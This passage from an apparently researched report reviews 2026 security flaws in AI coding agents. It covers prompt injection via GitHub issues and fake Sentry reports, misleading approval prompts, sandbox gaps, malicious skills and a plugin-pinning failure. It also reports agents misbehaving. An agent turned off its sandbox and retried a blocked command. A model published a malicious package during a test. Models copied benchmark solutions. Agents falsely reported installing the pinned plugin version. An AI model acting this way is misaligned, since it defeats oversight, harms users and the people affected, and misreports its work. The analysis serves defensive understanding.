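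In each case, a stranger's text on GitHub led the agent to reveal keys or tokens, which it could then publish on GitHub. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the stranger's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so that person would not have seen them by reading the issue first.

All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid Guan: $1,337 from Google, $500 from GitHub and $100 from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic had rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, which seems inconsistent with paying the least of the three. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later called it a known architectural limitation.

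None of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, although Anthropic expanded the security notes in its documentation. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew some users had set their pipelines to keep using a vulnerable version. Software that scans for known flaws would not warn them, because it relies on catalogue entries such as CVEs.

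The fixes were narrow as well. Google added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command used in the demonstration. Guan believes that a modified attack would still work on Anthropic's product, but he did not attempt a full bypass. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that in August the security company Novee presented further flaws in the three companies' agents that an attacker could exploit with a single GitHub issue.

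Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for these pipelines. The shop's labelling agent has to read strangers' issues and change labels, so under this rule it should have no access to secrets. It doesn't need a command line or a publishing token. But the key the harness uses to contact the model is difficult to remove, so the agent's tools must be unable to read it.

### False error reports

Developers at the keyboard can also receive a stranger's instructions through a service they trust. Sentry collects error reports from running software. The code of a website that uses Sentry typically contains a public address to which visitors' browsers send these reports. Sentry tells customers that the address is safe to publish because it can only receive reports, but anyone who finds it can send a false one.

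Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes false reports that resembled Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asks an agent to investigate recent errors, the agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command the attacker put in it. This is indirect prompt injection by a new route, though Tenet calls it "agentjacking" and presents it as a new class of attack. It resembles the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested, but their attacker had to control a service that the victim used, while an attacker using Sentry needs only a public address.

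Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose addresses accepted false reports. The attack also requires a developer who connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations were compromised. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. That rate can't be compared with attack success rates from academic tests without the number of attempts and the permission settings.

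Descriptions of the tests also differ. Tenet's summary reports that more than 100 agents acted on false errors "in controlled testing". Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test program, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. If so, the result is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because those developers were presumably using their normal settings. It would also mean that Tenet ran code on other companies' computers, which is hard to reconcile with "controlled testing".

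Tenet, which sells protection for agents, goes too far in claiming that no security control can detect the attack. A sandbox without open internet access could stop the agent from downloading the attacker's program, and a developer who read the approval prompt could refuse the command. A better-supported warning is that agents ran the program even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' results.

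Tenet informed Sentry on June 3. According to Tenet, as reported by Forkast, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Forkast later reported that by June 12 Sentry had added a filter for a specific piece of text from Tenet's demonstration. An attacker can avoid such a filter by using different text.

Sentry's refusal is easier to defend than its filter. Sentry is built to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, and it can't reliably recognise false ones. It could mark visitors' text as untrusted before passing it to an agent, but marking text did little to stop the adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The agent's harness, not Sentry's server, runs the command, so the harness's maker is in a better position to stop the attack.

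### Approval prompts that named the wrong file

An approval prompt is useful only if it describes what the agent is about to do. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, covers six coding agents that did not describe the action or did not ask for approval before taking it.

The attack uses symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. When a program writes to a link, it changes the file the link points to. Attackers have misused such links for decades, so programmers know to check where a link leads before writing to it. Wiz created a project in which a file with a harmless name was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. It then asked each agent to set up the project by following the instructions inside it. A malicious change to the sensitive file could give an attacker lasting control of the computer.

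| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompt with the harmless name | Rejected the report; newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | Proposed edit with the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Prompt with the harmless name | Fixed in version 1.19.6 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Undo button after the change | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
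| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report; no fix |

In Claude Code, the model correctly identified the sensitive file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed the user only the harmless name. A better model would not have fixed this, because the harness left out information that was already in the context.

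Anthropic rejected Wiz's report the day after receiving it. It said the case was outside its "current threat model", the set of attacks it tries to prevent, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz later noticed that newer versions warned about such links. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that after an internal review it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report.

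These accounts conflict, because Wiz says it tested version 2.1.42, which should already have had the warning. The warning may not have covered Wiz's case, or one of the companies may have a version number wrong. It is also strange that the reply Wiz quotes defended the prompt without mentioning a warning that Anthropic had just added.

Wiz has interests of its own, since it advertises a product that detects this attack and Google owns the company, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. Wiz praises Google's response, but it doesn't seem to have protected its owner, because it rated the flaw in Google's product as critical. It does overstate the industry's agreement when it writes that the majority of vendors chose to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability and fix it, because only three of the six vendors in its own table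 had a fix. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, warned that users of Augment and Windsurf might still be exposed.

### Commands that ran before the trust question

The harness is supposed to ask whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder before the agent starts work there. Manifold found several products that ran a stranger's command before asking.

One was Cursor's command-line agent, which has an option to work in a separate copy of the project so that it can't disturb the developer's own files. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, explains that before the trust prompt appeared, the agent prepared each copy by running a setup command that the project supplied. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project from GitHub and started the agent with this option would have run whatever command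 the stranger had chosen.

In 2025, Cursor had fixed a very similar flaw, CVE-2025-64109, in which another file in the same folder could start an attacker's program. That flaw had a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Cursor released the separate-copy feature five months after the fix.

Manifold reported the new flaw on July 20, 2026. By July 23, Cursor had released a build that waits for the user to answer the trust prompt before it runs the setup command. On July 29, Cursor closed the report as "informative", a label that means no security impact. It published no advisory and left the build out of its July changelog. Manifold disclosed the flaw publicly on August 10.

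In September, Manifold published eight flaws in seven agents that involved Git, the program most projects use to record changes. A project's Git settings can name a helper command for Git to run. Many agents run Git in the background to check which files have changed, and these seven did so without disabling such helpers. The harness would therefore run a hostile project's command before the model had received any text. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, this happened before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it happened before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build at the first keystroke.

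This attack is harder to deliver than the one on Cursor's setup command. An ordinary download through Git leaves out the sender's settings, so the victim has to get the complete project folder another way, such as in an archive or on a shared drive. Colleagues share projects this way, but it is unusual between strangers on GitHub.

When Manifold published, fixes were available for goose, Cursor and one of the two flaws in Claude Code. In Manifold's tests on September 1, the other Claude Code flaw could still be exploited in version 2.1.252, as could the flaws in Hermes Agent 0.21.0, Qwen Code 0.22.3 and Grok Build 1.0.13. That day, OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. It had already fixed the command-line version of Codex in release 0.131.0.

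The software company Sonar found that version 2.0.34 of Claude Code, released in November 2025, no longer ran one such Git command before the trust prompt, though a related problem remained. Manifold found the old behaviour again in version 2.1.193, from June 2026. Anthropic had fixed that route by version 2.1.196. According to The Hacker News, VS Code and the JetBrains editors once had this kind of flaw too, so vendors of coding agents could have learned from these older products. A routine test that opened a hostile project before each release would probably have caught the flaw's return in Claude Code.

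### Sandboxes that did not cover the whole harness

A sandbox should limit the damage even when a user trusts the wrong project. In several of these cases it had no effect because the command ran outside it.

Cursor's harness, for example, turned the sandbox off for the setup command, even if the user had explicitly turned it on. The July build delayed the command until after the trust prompt but still ran it outside the sandbox, and Manifold reported in August that this had not changed. The Git helpers also ran outside the sandbox. OpenAI confirms in its catalogue entry for one of the Codex flaws that the attacker's code could read, change or delete the user's files.

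Microsoft found a different gap in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in a build pipeline. Anthropic had foreseen that text from strangers might mislead the model, so when users without write access could trigger the agent, the harness ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed keys from the commands' environment. But the file-reading tool ran as part of the harness, which needs an API key to contact the model. In a laboratory test, Microsoft used a prompt injection to make this tool reveal the key. The attack also got past the model's tendency to refuse to print keys and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets.

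Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and on May 5 Anthropic released a fix, version 2.1.128, that stops the tool from opening certain system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it protects less well than running the tool in the sandbox, because Anthropic has to think of every file that might contain a secret. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code, but Anthropic's fix supports the finding.

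The researchers first asked an AI model to look for weaknesses from outside, but an hour of automated analysis produced nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code, including parts Anthropic had made hard to read. They also had to direct the model and check its findings.

These attacks used parts of the harness that the vendors had left outside the sandbox, and none of them broke the operating system's limits. Users can sandbox those parts too by running the whole harness in a virtual machine or container that holds no valuable keys.

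### The 2026 cases compared

The table gives the last status that a finder, vendor or news outlet reported for each case. A dated status may have changed by December 2026.

| Finder and date | Product | Promise that failed | Vendor's answer | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, February | Cline | Only Cline's team can publish Cline | No reply for five weeks, then removed the agent | Fixed; version 2.4.0 replaced the bad release |
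| Guan and colleagues, April | Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action, Copilot Agent | Strangers can't obtain a pipeline's secrets | Confirmed and paid; no advisories | Anthropic and Google fixes only partial; GitHub called it a known limitation (April) |
| Microsoft, reported in April | Claude Code GitHub Action | The agent can't read the harness's keys | Fixed in six days | Fixed in version 2.1.128 |
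| Tenet Security, June | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with Sentry | Error reports are only data | Sentry declined a wider fix | Filter for one piece of text (June) |
| Wiz, July | Six coding agents | The user decides on the actual change | Three fixed it, two gave no date, Anthropic rejected it | Augment and Windsurf unfixed (July 8); Claude Code shows a warning |
| Manifold, August | Cursor's command-line agent | Nothing runs before the user trusts the project | Fixed in three days; report closed as "informative" | Trust flaw fixed; sandbox gap open (August) |
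| Manifold, September | Seven coding agents | Opening a folder is safe until the user trusts it | Some vendors released fixes | Four of eight flaws open (September 1) |

### What counts as a vulnerability

Anthropic's reply to Wiz most clearly states the vendors' position that a user who trusts a folder and approves an action is responsible for the result. There is good reason for this view. Even without an agent, running a stranger's project has always been risky, because its test and build scripts can start any program. If every harm from a hostile project counted as a flaw in the agent, vendors could never finish fixing the agent. The trust prompt leaves the decision to the user, who is most likely to know where the project came from.

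This argument works only if the harness requests approval before running a command. In Cursor's separate-copy feature, and in the Git flaws in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the hostile command ran before the user had agreed to anything. Manifold says Cursor closed its report because an attack required the user to download or open a hostile project, and because Manifold had not shown that it could bypass the trust prompt. The first reason is true, but it also applied to the 2025 flaw that Cursor had accepted as a serious vulnerability, and the product is meant for opening projects. The second is hard to reconcile with Cursor's fix, which made the command wait for the trust prompt.

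A quick fix doesn't by itself prove that a vendor privately considered a report serious, because companies also tighten their products as a precaution. Anthropic gave that explanation for its warning about links. The greater problem with the "informative" label was that no advisory followed, so people who kept an older build of Cursor's agent had no notice explaining why they should update.

GhostApproval is a harder case, because the user had trusted the folder and, in three of the products, also approved an edit. Wiz argues that informed consent requires accurate information, and Anthropic's own rules support this. Claude Code is supposed to ask before its file tools leave the project folder, but a user who sees a prompt naming a file inside the folder has not been asked about a file outside it. Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment changed the file before the user could refuse, so their makers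 could appeal only to the user's trust in the folder. Trusting a folder does not give an agent permission to change files elsewhere on the computer.

The researchers' argument doesn't cover every case. In agentjacking, a developer might accept the attacker's command even if the approval prompt showed it in full, thinking it came from Sentry. More accurate prompts would help little in this case, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused even a clearly dangerous command. In an unattended pipeline there is no user to inform, so whoever gave the agent its access is responsible. Cline's maintainers chose to let any GitHub user start an agent that could run shell commands, and they accepted the blame. Anthropic could fairly point to that choice, but it has less of an excuse for its own product, Claude Code Security Review, which Guan criticised for having more tools than a review needs.

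Some disputes may come from poor handling of reports. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes seven months of attempts to report another flaw. Cursor's security chief acknowledged that an automated process had failed, but the resubmitted report was then closed as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it and reproduced the problem. Lumia Security also had a Cursor report closed as out of scope, and thinks the reviewer misunderstood it. Anthropic blamed an automatic reply for its refusal to comment on Wiz's findings. Mindgard and Lumia are describing their own disputes, but HackerOne's reversal shows that the first decision on a report can be wrong.

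These decisions also make the public CVE catalogue misleading. GhostApproval has one CVE for Amazon Q and one for Cursor, but Wiz lists none for Claude Code, Augment or Windsurf. A company that chose its coding agent by counting CVEs would penalize two vendors that fixed the flaw, but not the two that had left users without a fix.

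## Autumn 2026: plugins, skills and built-in browsers

Developers can run a stranger's code by installing a skill or plugin, even if they never open a stranger's project. Early in 2026, criminals began uploading many malicious skills to a public registry. In September, a start-up showed that four leading agents could install a version of a plugin other than the one a marketplace had reviewed and still report success.

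### How add-ons reach an agent

Anyone can write a skill. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and within about three months public registries listed more than 98,000 of them, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). (These researchers are not the team that built AIShellJack.) The two registries they studied collected skills automatically from GitHub and did not vet them. In January 2026, no vendor ran an official registry that covered every skill in use.

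Plugins usually come from marketplaces, which list plugins and where to download them. OpenAI curates one for Codex. But Codex also reads marketplaces added by the user or listed in the project's folder, according to *Codex CLI Plugin Management from the Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026). A downloaded project can therefore bring its own source of plugins.

Suppose the developer at the online shop installs a plugin that writes release notes. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that everything in a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions. The developer agreed only to the installation, but a skill in the plugin may start a command that calls a script, which then contacts an MCP server. Updates are not verified, so reinstalling the plugin fetches whatever version its maker published last. Some marketplaces try to prevent this by fixing each plugin to a reviewed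 version.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published a common plugin format on August 6, 2026. The same plugin can now run in Cursor, VS Code, Copilot, ChatGPT, Codex and Kiro, which saves work for both honest and dishonest plugin makers. According to *Agent Plugins 1.0* (Vaughan, 2026), the format has no way to verify that a plugin comes from its claimed author and does not require a sandbox.

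### What the registry studies counted

Most of the figures that people quote about malicious skills come from two studies from February 2026. One is by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*. Their employer, the security company Snyk, publicised this research as "ToxicSkills". The other is by Liu and colleagues, who work at universities.

| | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
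|---|---|---|
| Main source | ClawHub | skills.rest and skillsmp.com |
| Collected | Early February 2026 | January 2026 |
| Skills | 3,984 | 98,380 |
| Flagged by software | 534 (13.4%) with a critical issue | 4,287 (4.4%) |
| Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| Method of confirmation | People reviewed some of the flagged skills | Researchers ran the flagged skills and reviewed those that behaved suspiciously |

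Snyk's scanner looked for three kinds of critical issue: deceptive instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Suspicious downloads were the most common, found in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. They can include a file from a GitHub user with no reputation, which a legitimate skill might also need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every flagged skill, so probably more than 76 skills were malicious.

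They report that the critical checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills from another registry, skills.sh. Both tests were easy, because the scanner itself had found the malicious skills and so was unlikely to miss many of them, and popular skills are probably tidier than the obscure ones that make up most of a registry.

Liu and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspicious skills in an isolated environment containing fake keys and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then examined each of the 762 separately and called it malicious only if they agreed.

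The 13.4% is therefore the share of skills with a warning sign, while the 157 are skills that researchers observed behaving maliciously. The first group can include skills that are carelessly written but not malicious, and the second can miss malicious skills that wait before acting. Flagged shares from different scans are also hard to compare, because each scanner has its own rules. Liu and colleagues cite two other scans, which flagged 10.7% and 26.1% of skills.

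Their total is a minimum. They rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, and 1.9% were attacks. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. If a tenth of the skills with such triggers were malicious, the true total would be more than three times as high.

The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since a single attacker had made 54.1% of the 157. About 84% of the problems were in the plain-language instructions, not in program code, so a conventional malware scanner would probably miss many of them. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. Eight of the 76 that Snyk found were still available when its researchers published their findings.

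### ClawHavoc and later counts

ClawHub mainly serves OpenClaw, the personal agent that Cline's tampered release installed, but its malicious skills have also targeted Claude Code users. The largest known campaign on ClawHub is ClawHavoc. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), its skills contained instructions for agents to download a program that steals passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

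*SKILLLITE* (2026), a study of ways to detect malicious skills, cites a March report by Cisco that the ClawHavoc campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the ClawHub registry. The percentage is doubtful because it implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. Snyk found about that many at the start of February, but its scanner flagged only 534 of them for any critical issue. The campaign may have grown by March, but ClawHub was growing quickly too, so 800 skills would have been less than 20% of it.

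Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the use of prompt injection in these skills "unprecedented", but *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that most of the malicious skills it examined were familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting. Of the 703 skills, all from ClawHub, 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install something else first. The paper also concludes that the sample reflects a few large campaigns.

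Registries' security checks have helped only partly. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills in seven registries and manually confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that claimed to have security protections.

None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download numbers. The model may offer little protection to people who installed one. Vaughan cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious test skills, in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72–74% of the time on Qwen Code.

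### Plugin4Shell: the agents did not check the pin

In 2025, Invariant Labs recommended pinning as one remedy against rug pulls. A marketplace pins a plugin by recording an identifier for the exact version it has reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not keep this promise. They requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could make them install other code, which would run with the user's permissions. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

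This is a clearer failure than most of the flaws researchers found in approval prompts and sandboxes earlier in the year. Vendors could often answer those reports by arguing that the user had trusted a folder or approved an action. Here, the user and the marketplace had both done what the vendors recommended, and the user could not have noticed the change because the agent's report was wrong.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Four companies had independently left out this check, perhaps because each assumed that a request for a particular version would always return that version.

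AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to do anything. The term fits Claude Code and Codex best, since Trent reports that both update plugins automatically by default. GitHub documents a command that updates installed plugins in Copilot's command-line agent, so an attacker might have had to wait until the user ran it.

AIR built working demonstrations in May and told the vendors in June, according to Trent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot by September 21, and Trent's overview of October 26 mentions none. Copilot users in December have reason to assume the flaw is still open unless a release note announces a fix.

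Google decided not to fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, and it directed users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Retiring a tool is reasonable, but anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI will still have the flaw. Marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem for these users, because the agent does the installing. Trent advises users to turn off automatic updates wherever an agent does not verify what it installs. That would protect plugins that are already installed, but not new installations.

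### What AIR and Snyk sell

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter to companies that use agents, and says in its post that customers with both "were not affected by Plugin4Shell". It also argues there that no marketplace can fully close the gap, so any protection beyond what a marketplace could offer presumably came from the filter.

AIR also wrongly describes Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". In July 2025, Check Point reported that Cursor trusted an MCP server's name even after someone replaced the program behind it. AIR itself had already written about the takeover of 925 skills that 134,000 agents used. AIR could more plausibly claim to be the first to show that pinning failed in several vendors' agents at once.

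The headline's "millions of agents affected" is plausible as a rough count of vulnerable installations, since all four products are popular, but misleading as a count of people in danger, because an attack required a plugin from a marketplace and control of that plugin's repository. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026) reports that AIR also points to Copilot's use by nearly 90% of Fortune 500 companies. But that figure is a share of companies, and Microsoft uses the Copilot name for both its office assistant and GitHub's coding agent. Trent mentions AIR's demonstrations but no criminal use of the flaw.

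Snyk's publicity has similar problems. It told readers who had installed a skill in the past month that "there's a 13% chance it contains a critical security flaw". This would be true only if people picked skills at random from ClawHub and every skill Snyk flagged as critical really had such a flaw. In Snyk's own technical report, none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh had a critical issue. Snyk also called its 3,984 skills the largest publicly available collection known, although Liu and colleagues had gathered about 25 times as many the month before. Its researchers recommend installing MCP-Scan, a scanner that Invariant announced in 2025 and Snyk now describes as its own.

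A security company gains attention, and probably customers, by reporting a large number or claiming a "first". This is a good reason to doubt such claims, but a weaker reason to doubt that the flaw exists, because other people can often check that. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response to AIR's report. Vendors have an interest in playing down flaws, and the public would know much less about these products without companies such as AIR.

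### EMBRACE: browsers inside coding tools

Some coding tools now have a built-in browser so that the agent can preview a website it is working on. An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. It stops pages from running commands on the computer or changing the address bar, and it stops a local file from reading other files. In October, Forever Security reported that each of five products broke one of these rules, a pattern it named EMBRACE, according to Zorz (2026) in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code*.

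| Product | What could happen | Vendor's answer | Status on October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could lead the agent to run an attacker's command after one approval | Fixed it | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | The browser could display a false address | Fixed it | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Declined Forever's report, but accepted one from another company | Not listed among the open flaws |
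| VS Code | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | Declined the report | Open |
| Codex | A file in a project could read the rest of the disk | No reply to a report of July 27 | Open |

The last three flaws could expose login keys and access tokens to anyone who persuaded a developer to open a hostile project and click one link. Anthropic and Microsoft replied that the user had already agreed to trust the project. But both companies designed their products, Claude Desktop and VS Code, to confine a local page to its project folder, so they evidently did not intend a trusted project to have access to everything. Their restrictions were incomplete, and Codex had none.

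Anthropic's position is also hard to follow because the company declined Forever's July 23 report but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. The reports may have differed in an important way, or different reviewers may have judged them.

In Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked the attacker's command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Devin was similarly persistent in 2025, when it fixed the permissions of a hostile program.

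Gal Weizman of Forever told Zorz that the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because people have to accept it to get any work done. That is an overstatement, since a developer who has doubts about a project can still refuse to open it. The five flaws also differ more than their shared name suggests. A false address can help a scammer but is much less serious than a file that can read the whole disk.

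### Harm outside tests

*AI risk and resilience*, a September 2026 report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes an attack on an unnamed software company. The attacker took over an active session of a coding assistant on a developer's computer. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the recommendation was accepted, the attacker installed data-stealing software and collected the developer's GitHub tokens.

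The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a worm that copies itself between repositories, into about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm stole passwords, keys and the source code of the company's products. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's packages, and a second employee's computer became infected after downloading it.

The damage was serious, but it is unclear how much of it the assistant caused. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) points out that Mandiant does not explain when the attack happened or how the attacker took over the session. Someone who already controls a developer's session may have other ways to install a program. As in the Nx compromise, stolen tokens and ordinary malware probably caused most of the harm.

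Mandiant recommends checking every package an assistant suggests against an approved list and keeping long-lived tokens where add-ons cannot read them. It also suggests downloading packages through an internal store. It gives Google's own product as an example, but a competitor's would work equally well.

Other attackers have planted files that coding tools run automatically. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories on June 5, 2026, after someone used a contributor's stolen account to add such files to one of them. The files would steal passwords and keys when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. The 73 repositories did not necessarily all contain the files, and the figure doesn't measure how many developers lost data. In August, a separate worm poisoned hundreds of npm packages and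 planted similar files for Claude Code and VS Code, The Hacker News reports.

Criminals also use prompt injection. In March, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group it calls UNC6780, which used prompt injection against coding assistants as one of several methods. The group steals AI credentials and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Mandiant gives no success rate for the prompt injections, so these incidents can't be compared with the laboratory tests.

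Some harm involved no outside attacker. Trent describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, which happened while its model Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a security test. Anthropic was supposed to have isolated the test from the internet, but the isolation failed. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, acting as if it were still in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The people affected had not chosen to use an agent.

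Agents have also leaked data during routine work. The company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). The images, some of which showed billing records, had ended up there during AI-assisted code reviews.

In early November, three companies that provide services to software developers, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed breaches. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, links such attacks to hackers who steal AI access tokens, which let them run models at the owner's expense, and who use AI to attack faster. An "AI-linked" breach need not involve a flaw in a coding agent, because a thief can use a stolen token whether it came from an agent,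 a settings file or an employee's email.

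## 2026: coding agents tested on real work

By December 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Devin resolved about one SWE-bench issue in seven when Cognition launched it in March 2024. By mid-2026, leading models were passing four in five tasks on a successor meant to be harder. Several groups tried to find out in 2026 whether the finished work is good enough for developers to use without checking it.

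### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were nearly impossible to solve from the issue alone, as Cognition had noticed when it tested Devin. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Vendors then routinely reported a score on it when they announced new models.

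OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

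Most often, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. One task required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests covered work that the issue didn't describe. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the agent saw the description of only one.

OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

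The models had also seen some of the answers, since the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, and correctly linked it to a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. This is good evidence that all three companies had trained on parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from that training.

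### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critic's objection published the day after OpenAI's announcement, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done partly with Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests dated from before the project had fixed a bug, so an agent that wrote correct code would fail them.

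OpenAI later agreed. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

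The pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is suspiciously high, because even without the tasks whose tests were too lenient, roughly a quarter of the benchmark had faults that should have made a correct solution likely to fail. Some models may have guessed the missing details well, but others cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Endor Labs had found agents doing the same in its security tests.

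OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. In June, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, a benchmark for long coding tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced it as a way to measure the limits of agents working alone.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In its first audit, OpenAI concentrated on tasks that models had failed and found tests that rejected correct code. METR examined solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) that project maintainers would have turned down about half of them.

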